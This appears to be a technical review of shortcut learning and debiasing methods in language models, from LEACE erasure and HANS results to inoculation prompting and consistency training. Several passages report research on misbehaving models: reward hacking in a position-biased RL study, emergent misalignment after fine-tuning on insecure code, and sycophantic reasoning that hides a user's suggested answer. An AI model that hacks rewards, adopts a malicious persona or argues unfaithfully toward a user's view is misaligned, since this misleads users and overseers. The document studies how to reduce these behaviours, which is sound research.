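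The method can only use features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important features before that layer. They retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Linear erasure

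If the cue were missing from a model's vectors, no later layer could use it. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, guarantees a limited version of this. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can predict a concept from a set of vectors better than a constant guess if and only if the vectors have the same mean for every value of the concept. LEACE makes these means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

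r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

The matrix W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a cue that is either present or absent, the erasure removes at most one direction.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE equalises the average vectors for women and men overall, whereas this gap compares women and men within the same profession.

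A small example shows why that difference matters for shortcuts. Suppose the label y and the cue z are each +1 or −1, and they agree in 90% of the training examples. A model's vector has two coordinates, m = y + noise for the meaning and c = z + noise for the cue. The average of yz is 0.8, so m also correlates with the cue. LEACE leaves only m − 0.8c, the one combination of the two coordinates that is uncorrelated with the cue.

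| Label y | Cue z | Average of m − 0.8c |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.8 |

A classifier fitted to this combination is least certain where the cue is right and most certain where it is wrong. It uses the cue in reverse, even though no linear classifier can detect the cue across the whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts such global erasure with erasure within each class of the task. In this example, erasing within each class would remove c and keep m, as would balancing the data before fitting LEACE.

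The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that LEACE can leave a cue in the way an image model's features vary together, where a classifier with squared terms can still detect it.

### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies erasure while a language model is being fine-tuned. Researchers first choose directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. They then subtract the activations' projection onto those directions at every forward pass, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes. The model therefore cannot lower its training loss by using those directions.

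In one test, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also begins to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) treat this as a shortcut, because a malicious persona fits all the training examples. They quote results for two versions of CAFT, which lowered the share of such answers from 4.0% to 0.5% and 2.4%. The share of insecure completions, which measures how well the model learned its intended task, fell from 93.9% to 84.8% and 87.3%. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so both versions kept more than 80% of the increase from fine-tuning.

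Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that removing a concept also removes any legitimate use the model had for it. They instead leave the activations alone and subtract the unwanted direction from each weight update, so fine-tuning cannot add reliance on it. They find the direction by fine-tuning once without this subtraction and taking the largest component of the change in the weights. In the same test, after three passes through the data, the model gave no harmful answers and wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time.

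The choice of direction mattered. When they used a direction derived from labelled answers, 0.6% of answers were harmful after one pass but 3.3% were after two. They believe the model had found new directions for the same persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar failure in earlier work, where a penalty on one personality direction led the model to represent the trait along others. CAFT also had limited success in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where removing five directions during training only modestly reduced the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations.

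### Cue definitions that a program can run

In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these methods using the same automatically discovered cues. Their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. A second language model checks the code against the description.
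2. The system runs every line of code on 5,000 MNLI pairs and tests whether the pattern goes with a label. The odds of that label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it, after a correction for the number of tests. The association must then hold again in a separate 30% of the pairs.
3. For each remaining pattern, the system looks at pairs where the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often.
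4. Language models edit the pattern out of examples, in the test that confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. A cue passes if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

On MNLI, 625 proposals were reduced to ten cues before the editing test. Because the definitions are executable, the same code can sort the training data into balanced groups without human annotation. The code also makes omissions easy to spot: the definition of negation includes "no", "never" and "nothing", for instance, but not "nobody", one of the strongest cues in SNLI. More seriously, a single line of code cannot capture a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

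The counterfactual test depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 accepted NLI edits had kept the correct label, counting borderline cases as failures. For sentiment, none of the 13 testable cues passed. All of them were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which express the correct answer. This result is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show that sentiment classifiers have no shortcuts.

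### Results on HANS

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The toxicity columns give the lowest accuracy among 16 groups in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Each group combines a label with one of eight identities that a comment may mention.

| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | Toxicity, BERT | Toxicity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
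| Ordinary training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| DFR | – | – | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| DFR groups, whole model fine-tuned | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| LEACE | 57.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2 | 72.5 | – | – |

Product of experts did best on HANS. The version that also gave more weight to rare combinations of cue and label raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points and RoBERTa's by 4.1. BERT's gain is well above the 4.4-point standard deviation between runs, but the difference between the two versions is not. Most of BERT's improvement was on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, where accuracy rose from 10% to 55%, with a standard deviation of almost 19 points. Accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs reached only 19%.

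Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, so the averages in Ravuru and Srivastava imply that BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs was about 93% with the best method and 85% with Just Train Twice. These figures don't support their statement that every method except LEACE kept this accuracy above 97%. The gains are still real, but the methods also shifted the model somewhat towards answering "non-entailment".

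LEACE shifted BERT's answers much further in that direction. Accuracy rose to 50% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs but fell from 99% to about 75% on entailed ones. MNLI accuracy also fell by about 15 points, compared with 2 points when Belrose and colleagues erased gender from biographies. One possible reason, which the experiments do not test, is that word overlap and negation correlate strongly with the labels in MNLI, so erasing them may also have removed part of the meaning and reversed some of the cues, as in the example above.

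DFR was no better than ordinary training on NLI, and it lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points. It still made BERT less sensitive to the cues, reducing the effect of editing them out by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts. But a classifier can become less sensitive to a cue just by becoming less confident in general, so this measure is hard to interpret without accuracy on examples where the cue predicts the wrong label.

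### Why the ranking reversed on toxicity

On toxicity, DFR was the best method, and adding group weights to product of experts made it worse. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the different shortcuts in the two tasks. In CivilComments, the main cues are mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which all push the prediction towards "toxic". The frozen network separates toxic comments from harmless ones fairly well, so a new last layer only has to give these mentions less weight. The NLI cues depend on how two sentences relate to each other, and they point to three different labels. A new last layer can stop using word overlap but cannot recover who did what to whom if the frozen vectors do not encode it.

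The difference between the shortcuts is a better explanation for the reversal than the choice of test, although no experiment has isolated it. The tests do differ. The discovered cues covered six of the eight identities that define the CivilComments groups, so DFR trained on nearly the same groups it was tested on, whereas HANS uses new kinds of sentences. But DFR also did badly on a worst-group test for MNLI, where BERT's worst-group accuracy fell from 62% to 38% with groups based on negation.

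The toxicity results also show that automatic groups can replace manual ones. BERT's 71.8% is slightly above the 70.1% that earlier work reached with DFR and hand-labelled groups. Just Train Twice could not run on this task, because the first BERT model made errors on only about 3% of the examples, too few to train on.

Product of experts had a less visible drawback. With cues from UNMASK, it classified non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities more accurately than with cues from simpler discovery methods, but it missed more of the toxic comments about each one.

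More pretraining did not protect against every shortcut. Before debiasing, RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, was 22 points better on HANS but 3 points worse on the toxicity test.

### Transfer to sentiment and news topics

A model that has become better at inference might also do better on other tasks. An appendix to the UNMASK paper tests this by using models trained on MNLI, without further training, to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and the topic of news stories (AG News). The models estimated the probability that a text entailed each possible answer and chose the answer with the highest probability.

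| Change from ordinary training, in points | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | AG News, BERT | AG News, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts with group weights | +0.2 | −0.7 | −5.8 | −1.9 |
| DFR | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| LEACE | −0.8 | −3.6 | −1.2 | +4.1 |
| Just Train Twice | +2.0 | +3.0 | −12.6 | +9.0 |

The method that did best on HANS brought no clear benefit on either task. Just Train Twice helped RoBERTa on both, although it had lowered RoBERTa's HANS score. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that debiasing for NLI disrupts surface patterns that are useful elsewhere. Many of the drops in performance are too small to support this, since BERT's AG News accuracy varied between runs by 5 points with ordinary training and by 16 with Just Train Twice. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a higher HANS score reflects a general improvement in understanding. Even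 within NLI, BERT trained with product of experts scored between 23% and 30% on the three parts of ANLI, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

### Cues that remain readable after debiasing

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov measured how easily a cue can be extracted after debiasing. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from BERT's vectors whether the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. They measured compression, the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without the vectors divided by the number needed with them. Higher compression means the cue is easier to extract.

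| BERT model | Compression | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss with TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 |

All eight debiased MNLI models did better on HANS than the ordinary model, and the overlap cue was easier to extract from all of them. Strengthening the debiased focal loss also made the cue easier to extract. But among the eight models, the correlation between extractability and improvement on HANS was only 0.36 for lexical overlap and 0.63 for subsequences. For negation in MNLI, it was negative. On SNLI, two debiased models improved on HANS even though the overlap cue was harder to extract than after ordinary training.

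These methods may make a cue easier to extract from a model's representations because the model has to detect the cue to discount it. Training against a bias-only model rewards different behaviour when word overlap is high, so the model has to detect high overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov write that the extra information is "not necessarily a bad trait", since information about negation, for example, may help a model generalise.

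Whether leftover information matters depends on what is done with the model next. Fel and colleagues distinguish what a model represents from what it relies on. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without using it to decide. Belrose and colleagues similarly found that probes predicted a word's part of speech most accurately from BERT's earlier layers, but erasing that information harmed the model most in layer 11. For a finished classifier, editing the cue and checking whether the prediction changes is therefore better evidence of what the model relies on than a probe.

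Training the model further or building a new classifier on its vectors can bring previously harmless information back into use. After LEACE had removed everything a linear probe could find, Belrose and colleagues refitted only the final classifier, and the gender gap in the biographies nearly doubled. Researchers also apply erasure to reward models, whose scores then guide further training.

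## Known shortcuts in large language models and what fine-tuning does to them

BERT learns its NLI shortcuts when researchers fine-tune it on a dataset such as MNLI. A large language model can do the same task from instructions in a prompt, so the flaws of one dataset matter less. But it may have learned similar shortcuts in pretraining, and it can pick up new ones from examples in the prompt or from later fine-tuning.

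### Old cues in the models of 2023 and 2024

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested ten language models on six cues. Their test collection, Shortcut Suite, has 3,000 pairs for each of the three HANS heuristics. It also has three altered versions of 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, and none of the alterations should affect the correct answer:

- Negation: the hypothesis ends with an extra phrase such as "and green is not red".
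- Position: a phrase such as "red is red" appears five times at the start or end of one of the sentences.
- Style: a program has rewritten the premise in biblical English.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for prompts with instructions but no examples. For each HANS heuristic, the first figure is for entailed pairs and the second for non-entailed ones.

| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | LLaMA3-70B |
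|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 86 | 76 | 75 |
| Lexical overlap | 97 / 100 | 81 / 98 | 94 / 97 |
| Subsequence | 96 / 74 | 89 / 49 | 100 / 40 |
| Constituent | 97 / 80 | 78 / 47 | 84 / 11 |
| Negation | 54 | 53 | 60 |
| Position | 67 | 56 | 64 |
| Style | 70 | 63 | 64 |

BERT had got only 16% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right. Lexical overlap was no longer a problem for these three models, which are now several generations old, but the other two heuristics were. LLaMA3-70B wrongly accepted 89% of inferences such as the one from "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" to "The student waited."

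Negation lowered GPT-4's score the most, though the oddness of the added phrases probably caused some of the loss. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it scored 81% on ordinary pairs, 71% when the hypothesis ended with five neutral phrases, and 58% when the hypothesis ended with a single negated one, so the negation itself seems to matter. The style results are harder to interpret because the program that rewrote the premises may have changed the meaning of some of them.

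Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. One of their examples is LLaMA2-13B, whose accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs rose from 1% to 42%. But its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 96% to 54%, so the model had only become less inclined to answer "entailment". GPT-4's results are mixed. Reasoning raised its accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 80% to 94%, with almost no loss on entailed ones, but lowered its accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 74% to 61%.

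Their finding that larger models rely more on shortcuts has a similar weakness. With examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-70B got 3% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, compared with 60% for LLaMA2-7B. But the smaller model got only 53% of the entailed pairs right, so it was close to guessing on both kinds.

### Cues learned from examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can encourage a shortcut without changing the model's parameters. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three ordinary MNLI examples, its accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs fell from 84% to 39%, while accuracy on entailed ones rose from 70% to 93%. With examples from HANS instead, it scored 90% on the non-entailed pairs and 86% on the entailed ones. For all three heuristics, average accuracy over entailed and non-entailed pairs was higher with the HANS examples than with none, although Yuan and colleagues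 write that even these examples were worse than none. A few counterexamples in the prompt can therefore help, much as they do in training data.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted new cues in the prompt. They showed models four labelled texts and added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of those with one particular label. They then added the same sentence to test texts with the other label. On film reviews, the accuracy of OPT-13B, a language model from 2022, fell from 96% to 62%. Adding the sentence only to the prompt or only to the test texts changed accuracy by a few points at most in nearly every case, so the loss came mainly from the link between the sentence and the label. The effect appeared even when only one of eight examples contained the cue, and a distinctive writing style also worked as a cue.

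Tang and colleagues also report that larger models are more susceptible, but this depended on the dataset. On film reviews, the planted sentence lowered OPT-13B's score by 34 points and OPT-1.3B's by 22. On product reviews, it lowered OPT-13B's score by 35 points and OPT-1.3B's by 50.

### How much of the problem remains

HANS scores for newer language models are scarce and hard to compare. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) report a score of 57.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. They also report 65.1% for GPT-4, whereas the six HANS figures for GPT-4 in Shortcut Suite average about 90%. The two groups used different prompts, which may explain much of this gap. A low score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on word overlap.

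Other tests suggest that surface features still affected the large models of 2024 and 2025. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B scored 95% on metaphorical pairs whose two sentences were nearly identical and 89% on literal pairs that differed more. This is only a correlation, since the two sets of pairs also differ in other ways. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes a less familiar shortcut, in which a model associates a grammatical pattern with a subject area. The model can then respond to the pattern instead of the question's meaning. The paper reports this in OLMo-2, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o.

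By 2024, the simplest overlap cue had largely stopped misleading the strongest models, but negation and the other two heuristics still caused many errors. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and it is unclear how many of these errors they still make.

### Preferring sound reasoning to shortcut reasoning

Feng and colleagues' method, causal-contrastive preference optimisation (C2PO), trains a language model on pairs of written arguments:

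1. GPT-4o receives a question with its correct answer, and writes step-by-step reasoning that uses only the information given. This is the preferred reasoning, r⁺.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the reasoning so that it reaches a wrong answer by relying on a named shortcut, such as word overlap or the assumption that doctors are male. This is the dispreferred reasoning, r⁻.
3. The model in training learns to give r⁺ a higher probability than r⁻.

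The rewrite is a counterfactual edit of the reasoning that leaves the question unchanged. Feng and colleagues used MNLI, HANS, two collections of questions about stereotypes, and comparisons of chatbot replies to make 15,388 examples, each with a question and two arguments.

The method scores each argument by its average log-probability per token, so that length alone does not decide the comparison:

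S(x, r) = (β/|r|) Σ log π(r_t | x, r_<t)

With ΔS = S(x, r⁺) − S(x, r⁻), the loss is

−λ log σ(ΔS) + (1 − λ) max(0, δ − ΔS)².

The first term resembles the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models on pairs of better and worse replies. Its effect weakens once the model prefers r⁺, but the second term pushes the model further towards r⁺ until the gap reaches δ. This target is very demanding with the paper's settings of β = 0.1 and δ = 1, because the average log-probability per token has to be 10 higher for r⁺ than for r⁻, which means its tokens typically have to be about 22,000 times as probable.

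The table gives accuracy in per cent. StereoSet and WinoBias test for social stereotypes and were not part of the training data.

| Test and model | DPO | Best other method | C2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, LLaMA-2-13B | 57.9 | 86.1 | 95.9 |
| HANS, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 51.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| StereoSet, LLaMA-2-13B | 41.8 | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| StereoSet, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 33.4 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
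| WinoBias, LLaMA-2-13B | 50.7 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| WinoBias, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.1 |

The HANS scores are less impressive than they look. Feng and colleagues used separate examples for training and testing, but HANS pairs come from 30 templates, so training and test examples can still share a template. BERT had already reached 100% after training on HANS-like pairs. Three other preference methods scored between 96.9% and 99.0% on the DeepSeek model, so the special loss may add little there. Feng and colleagues say the HANS test focuses on lexical overlap, but they list all 30,000 HANS pairs as test data.

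There is little sign of transfer to the stereotype tests. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell which of two people a pronoun refers to, every method stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. On StereoSet, C2PO did best with LLaMA-2-13B but only matched another method with the DeepSeek model. The smaller 7B DeepSeek model's StereoSet score fell from 60.1% before preference training to between 43% and 51% after it, whether or not the training used C2PO. The paper gives two MNLI scores, 98.1% and 65.9%, for what appears to be the same trained model, so its claim that C2PO preserves ordinary accuracy is uncertain.

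### A shortcut learned from correct answers

Fine-tuning can also create a shortcut where none existed. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. They rewarded the models for choosing the correct option and for following the answer format, so a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

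On 135 new questions with shuffled options, the control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% and chose A 33% of the time. The version with biased training scored 26% and chose A 99% of the time. Accuracy also fell in the larger Llama 3.1-8B, from 82% to 31%, but the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy under the same training.

Many of the affected models could still do the maths. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then chose A. A second language model classified 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses as having reasoning that supported the right answer but a wrong final choice, compared with 6% for the control. The biased training had therefore affected the model's choice of option more than its ability to solve the problem.

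The bias toward answer A also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, on subjects such as biology and management. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on roughly 72% to 80% of them, compared with 24% to 32% for the controls. With 50 questions, a rate near 80% has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

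In another test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After biased training, it chose by position regardless of content, picking killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B.

Mishra and colleagues then continued training on shuffled questions for 200 steps. Qwen2.5-3B almost stopped contradicting its own reasoning on maths. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and two Llama 3.2-3B runs did so on 76% and 72%. The shortcut had spread from maths to other subjects, where the corrective training did not always remove it. Real training data rarely has such an extreme bias, and longer or more varied corrective training might have worked better. Still, a test confined to maths questions could miss a shortcut that persists in other subjects.

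### Naming the cue in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed training data but changes the prompt. During training, researchers add a request for the unwanted behaviour or a description of the unwanted cue. They leave this addition out at test time.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish text less surprising, so training changes the model's usual language less.

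*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on a shortcut. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Each prompt also listed the topics that the review mentioned, which made the cue easier to learn.

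The inoculation prompts described the cue, for example by stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. Wichers and colleagues tried six versions and averaged the results over at least ten training runs. The best version restored most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction at test time. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much less well, so the prompt had to identify the right cue.

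They also measured how strongly each instruction made the untrained model use the cue, by comparing its accuracy on reviews that fitted the pattern and reviews that reversed it. The correlation between this measure and accuracy after inoculated training was 0.90. Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of why. If T is how strongly a model shows a behaviour, then

change in T without the instruction = k(T_data − T_instruction).

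Here T_data is the level of the behaviour in the training data, T_instruction is the level that the instruction produces before training, and k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the level is 90 out of 100 in the data and, before training, the model's level is 10 without the instruction and 80 with it. If k = 1, ordinary training raises the level by 80 and inoculated training raises it by 10. In a separate experiment on traits such as brevity and playfulness, k was mostly close to 1.

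### Comparison with a bias-only model

Inoculation prompting and product of experts both supply the cue during training and remove it afterwards. Adding an instruction s to the prompt changes the size of the gradient on the logit of the correct label y from 1 − p(y|x) to 1 − p(y|x, s). If the instruction raises the model's probability for y from one third to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.67 to 0.10, as it does with an equally confident bias-only model.

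Both methods also require that the cue not fully determine the label. When He and colleagues' bias-only model predicted every training label perfectly, the main model received no gradient. In the restaurant data, the cue was never wrong either, but it only narrowed the rating to two or three values, so Llama 3 still had to use the review to choose between them. Llama 3 had also learned a good deal about sentiment before fine-tuning.

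The main difference is that a bias-only model is a separate network, whereas inoculation prompting relies on the language model to follow an instruction. This is convenient because a sentence replaces a second model, but the language model has to interpret the sentence correctly and follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it before training, possibly because the model refused, and that a more strongly worded prompt worked better.

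The instruction can also make the model rely on the cue again. When Wichers and colleagues included the instruction in the test prompt, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than an ordinarily trained model did. The method had made the shortcut depend on the prompt but had not removed it.

### Side effects of a fixed prompt

A model can tie everything it learns to a prompt that appears in all its training examples. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalisation and argue that it accounts for part of the reported benefit of inoculation prompting. They repeated seven experiments from the two original papers and added controls with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. In several cases, the irrelevant prompts also reduced the unwanted behaviour. A fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed wanted behaviour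 too, and in the experiment with Spanish and capitals it weakened both traits.

Using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt often restored the wanted behaviour, but in most experiments it also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the original effect came from conditionalisation. They did not repeat the restaurant experiment, in which prompts about food and shoe size failed, which suggests that a change of prompt alone explains only a small part of the gain. Each of their results came from a single training run.

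Similar prompts can trigger the unwanted behaviour too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a version that uses an invented word as the signal. The model often still showed the behaviour when given English synonyms instead of the word, or when told that the signal did not apply, though the strength varied widely between runs. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes pairing the inoculation prompt with some clean responses during training, so that the prompt does not always appear with the unwanted behaviour. This greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour under that prompt, though a substantial amount remained, and kept most of the wanted traits.

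## Training a model to answer the same with and without a cue

Like inoculation prompting, consistency training changes the training prompt. It adds a cue and trains the model to give the same answer it gives without the cue. This resembles label-preserving augmentation, but the target is the model's own answer, so the method doesn't need correct labels.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

If a user suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, a language model may argue for that answer without mentioning the suggestion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method (BCT) to prevent this:

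1. Give the model a clean question, without the cue, and record its reasoning and answer, y.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue, x′, by minimising −log π(y | x′).

Because the suggested option is random, it is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests.

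Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with direct answers. They added the same number of general instructions so that the model would still follow instructions well. The only cue in training was a suggested answer, which appeared in 64 wordings and a negated version at various places in the prompt. They also trained a control model on its own responses to questions without a cue, because extra fine-tuning alone could change the results.

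The test datasets were not part of the training, and their cues always pointed to a wrong option. The table gives the biased reasoning rate, which is how often a model chose that option with the cue minus how often it chose it without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and option order, the table instead gives how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | What the prompt contains | Before | Control | BCT |
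|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user suggests an option | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | The user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Planted answer | The model appears to have already given a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrong example | The same question appears as an example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong argument | Somebody argues for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
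| Black squares | A square marks the right option in the examples and a wrong one in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight | In the examples, good bets won and bad bets lost | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact | A trivial fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Option order | Two replies to compare, in either order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the effects of the other eight cues by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. It did better than the control on every cue except option order.

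Chua and colleagues suggest that most of these cues work by anchoring the model to one option, so a model that learns to ignore one anchor also resists others. A wrong argument may work differently, by giving the model flawed reasoning to copy, and option order involves no text that the model could learn to ignore. This account is tentative, because the planted answer is among the cues most like the trained one, yet its effect fell by only 26%, compared with 59% for the black squares. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they see no obvious pattern.

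Varying the wording of the suggestion in training helped the repair transfer to untrained cues. The average reduction on those cues was 37%, compared with 20% when training used a single wording. But the training did not make the model more consistent in general. Its answers to ten paraphrases of the same question varied slightly more than before, as did the control's.

Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. On tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, an early sign that the model might also ignore text it should use.

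The method needs a version of the prompt without the cue. If the cue is a suggested answer, a researcher can delete it. If the cue is the order of the answer options, no such version exists, because the options always come in some order.

### Training on invented opinions

Following a suggested answer is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used correct labels to train models to resist it in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. A program turned examples from 17 labelled datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. It then added a fictional professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true.

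Wei and colleagues removed from the training data every claim that the model misclassified when no opinion was present. They reasoned that a model can't learn that a claim's truth is independent of the user's opinion unless it can already classify the claim correctly. On false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM was almost perfectly accurate after training with this filter, but behaved erratically after training without it.

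The training data contained no sums and no questions of opinion, but the trained models matched the user's view 4.7 to 10 percentage points less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research. The larger models also rejected nearly all the false sums that the user endorsed, though they had tended to agree before training. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept every false sum. All these tests used an opinion stated by the user as the cue, so they show transfer to new subjects but don't test transfer to other cues.

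### Matching activations

BCT makes the model's words consistent but does not directly constrain how it processes the prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal vectors instead. The loss is the average of

‖h_θ,t,l(cued prompt) − h_init,t,l(clean prompt)‖²

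over layers l and token positions t. Here h_θ is a vector in the model being trained, and h_init is the corresponding vector in the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

An experiment without any training suggested that a model could learn to answer the same with and without a cue. Irpan and colleagues copied Gemma 2 2B's activations from the prompt without the cue into the model as it processed the prompt with the cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

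They then compared the two training methods. The first three columns of figures show how often, as a percentage, each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and the last three show its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

| Model | Avoided, before | Avoided, BCT | Avoided, ACT | MMLU, before | MMLU, BCT | MMLU, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 | 62 | 64 | 61 | 62 | 59 |
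| Gemma 2 27B | 70 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 79 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 | 74 | 73 | 66 | 66 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 89 | 87 | 90 | 89 | 88 |

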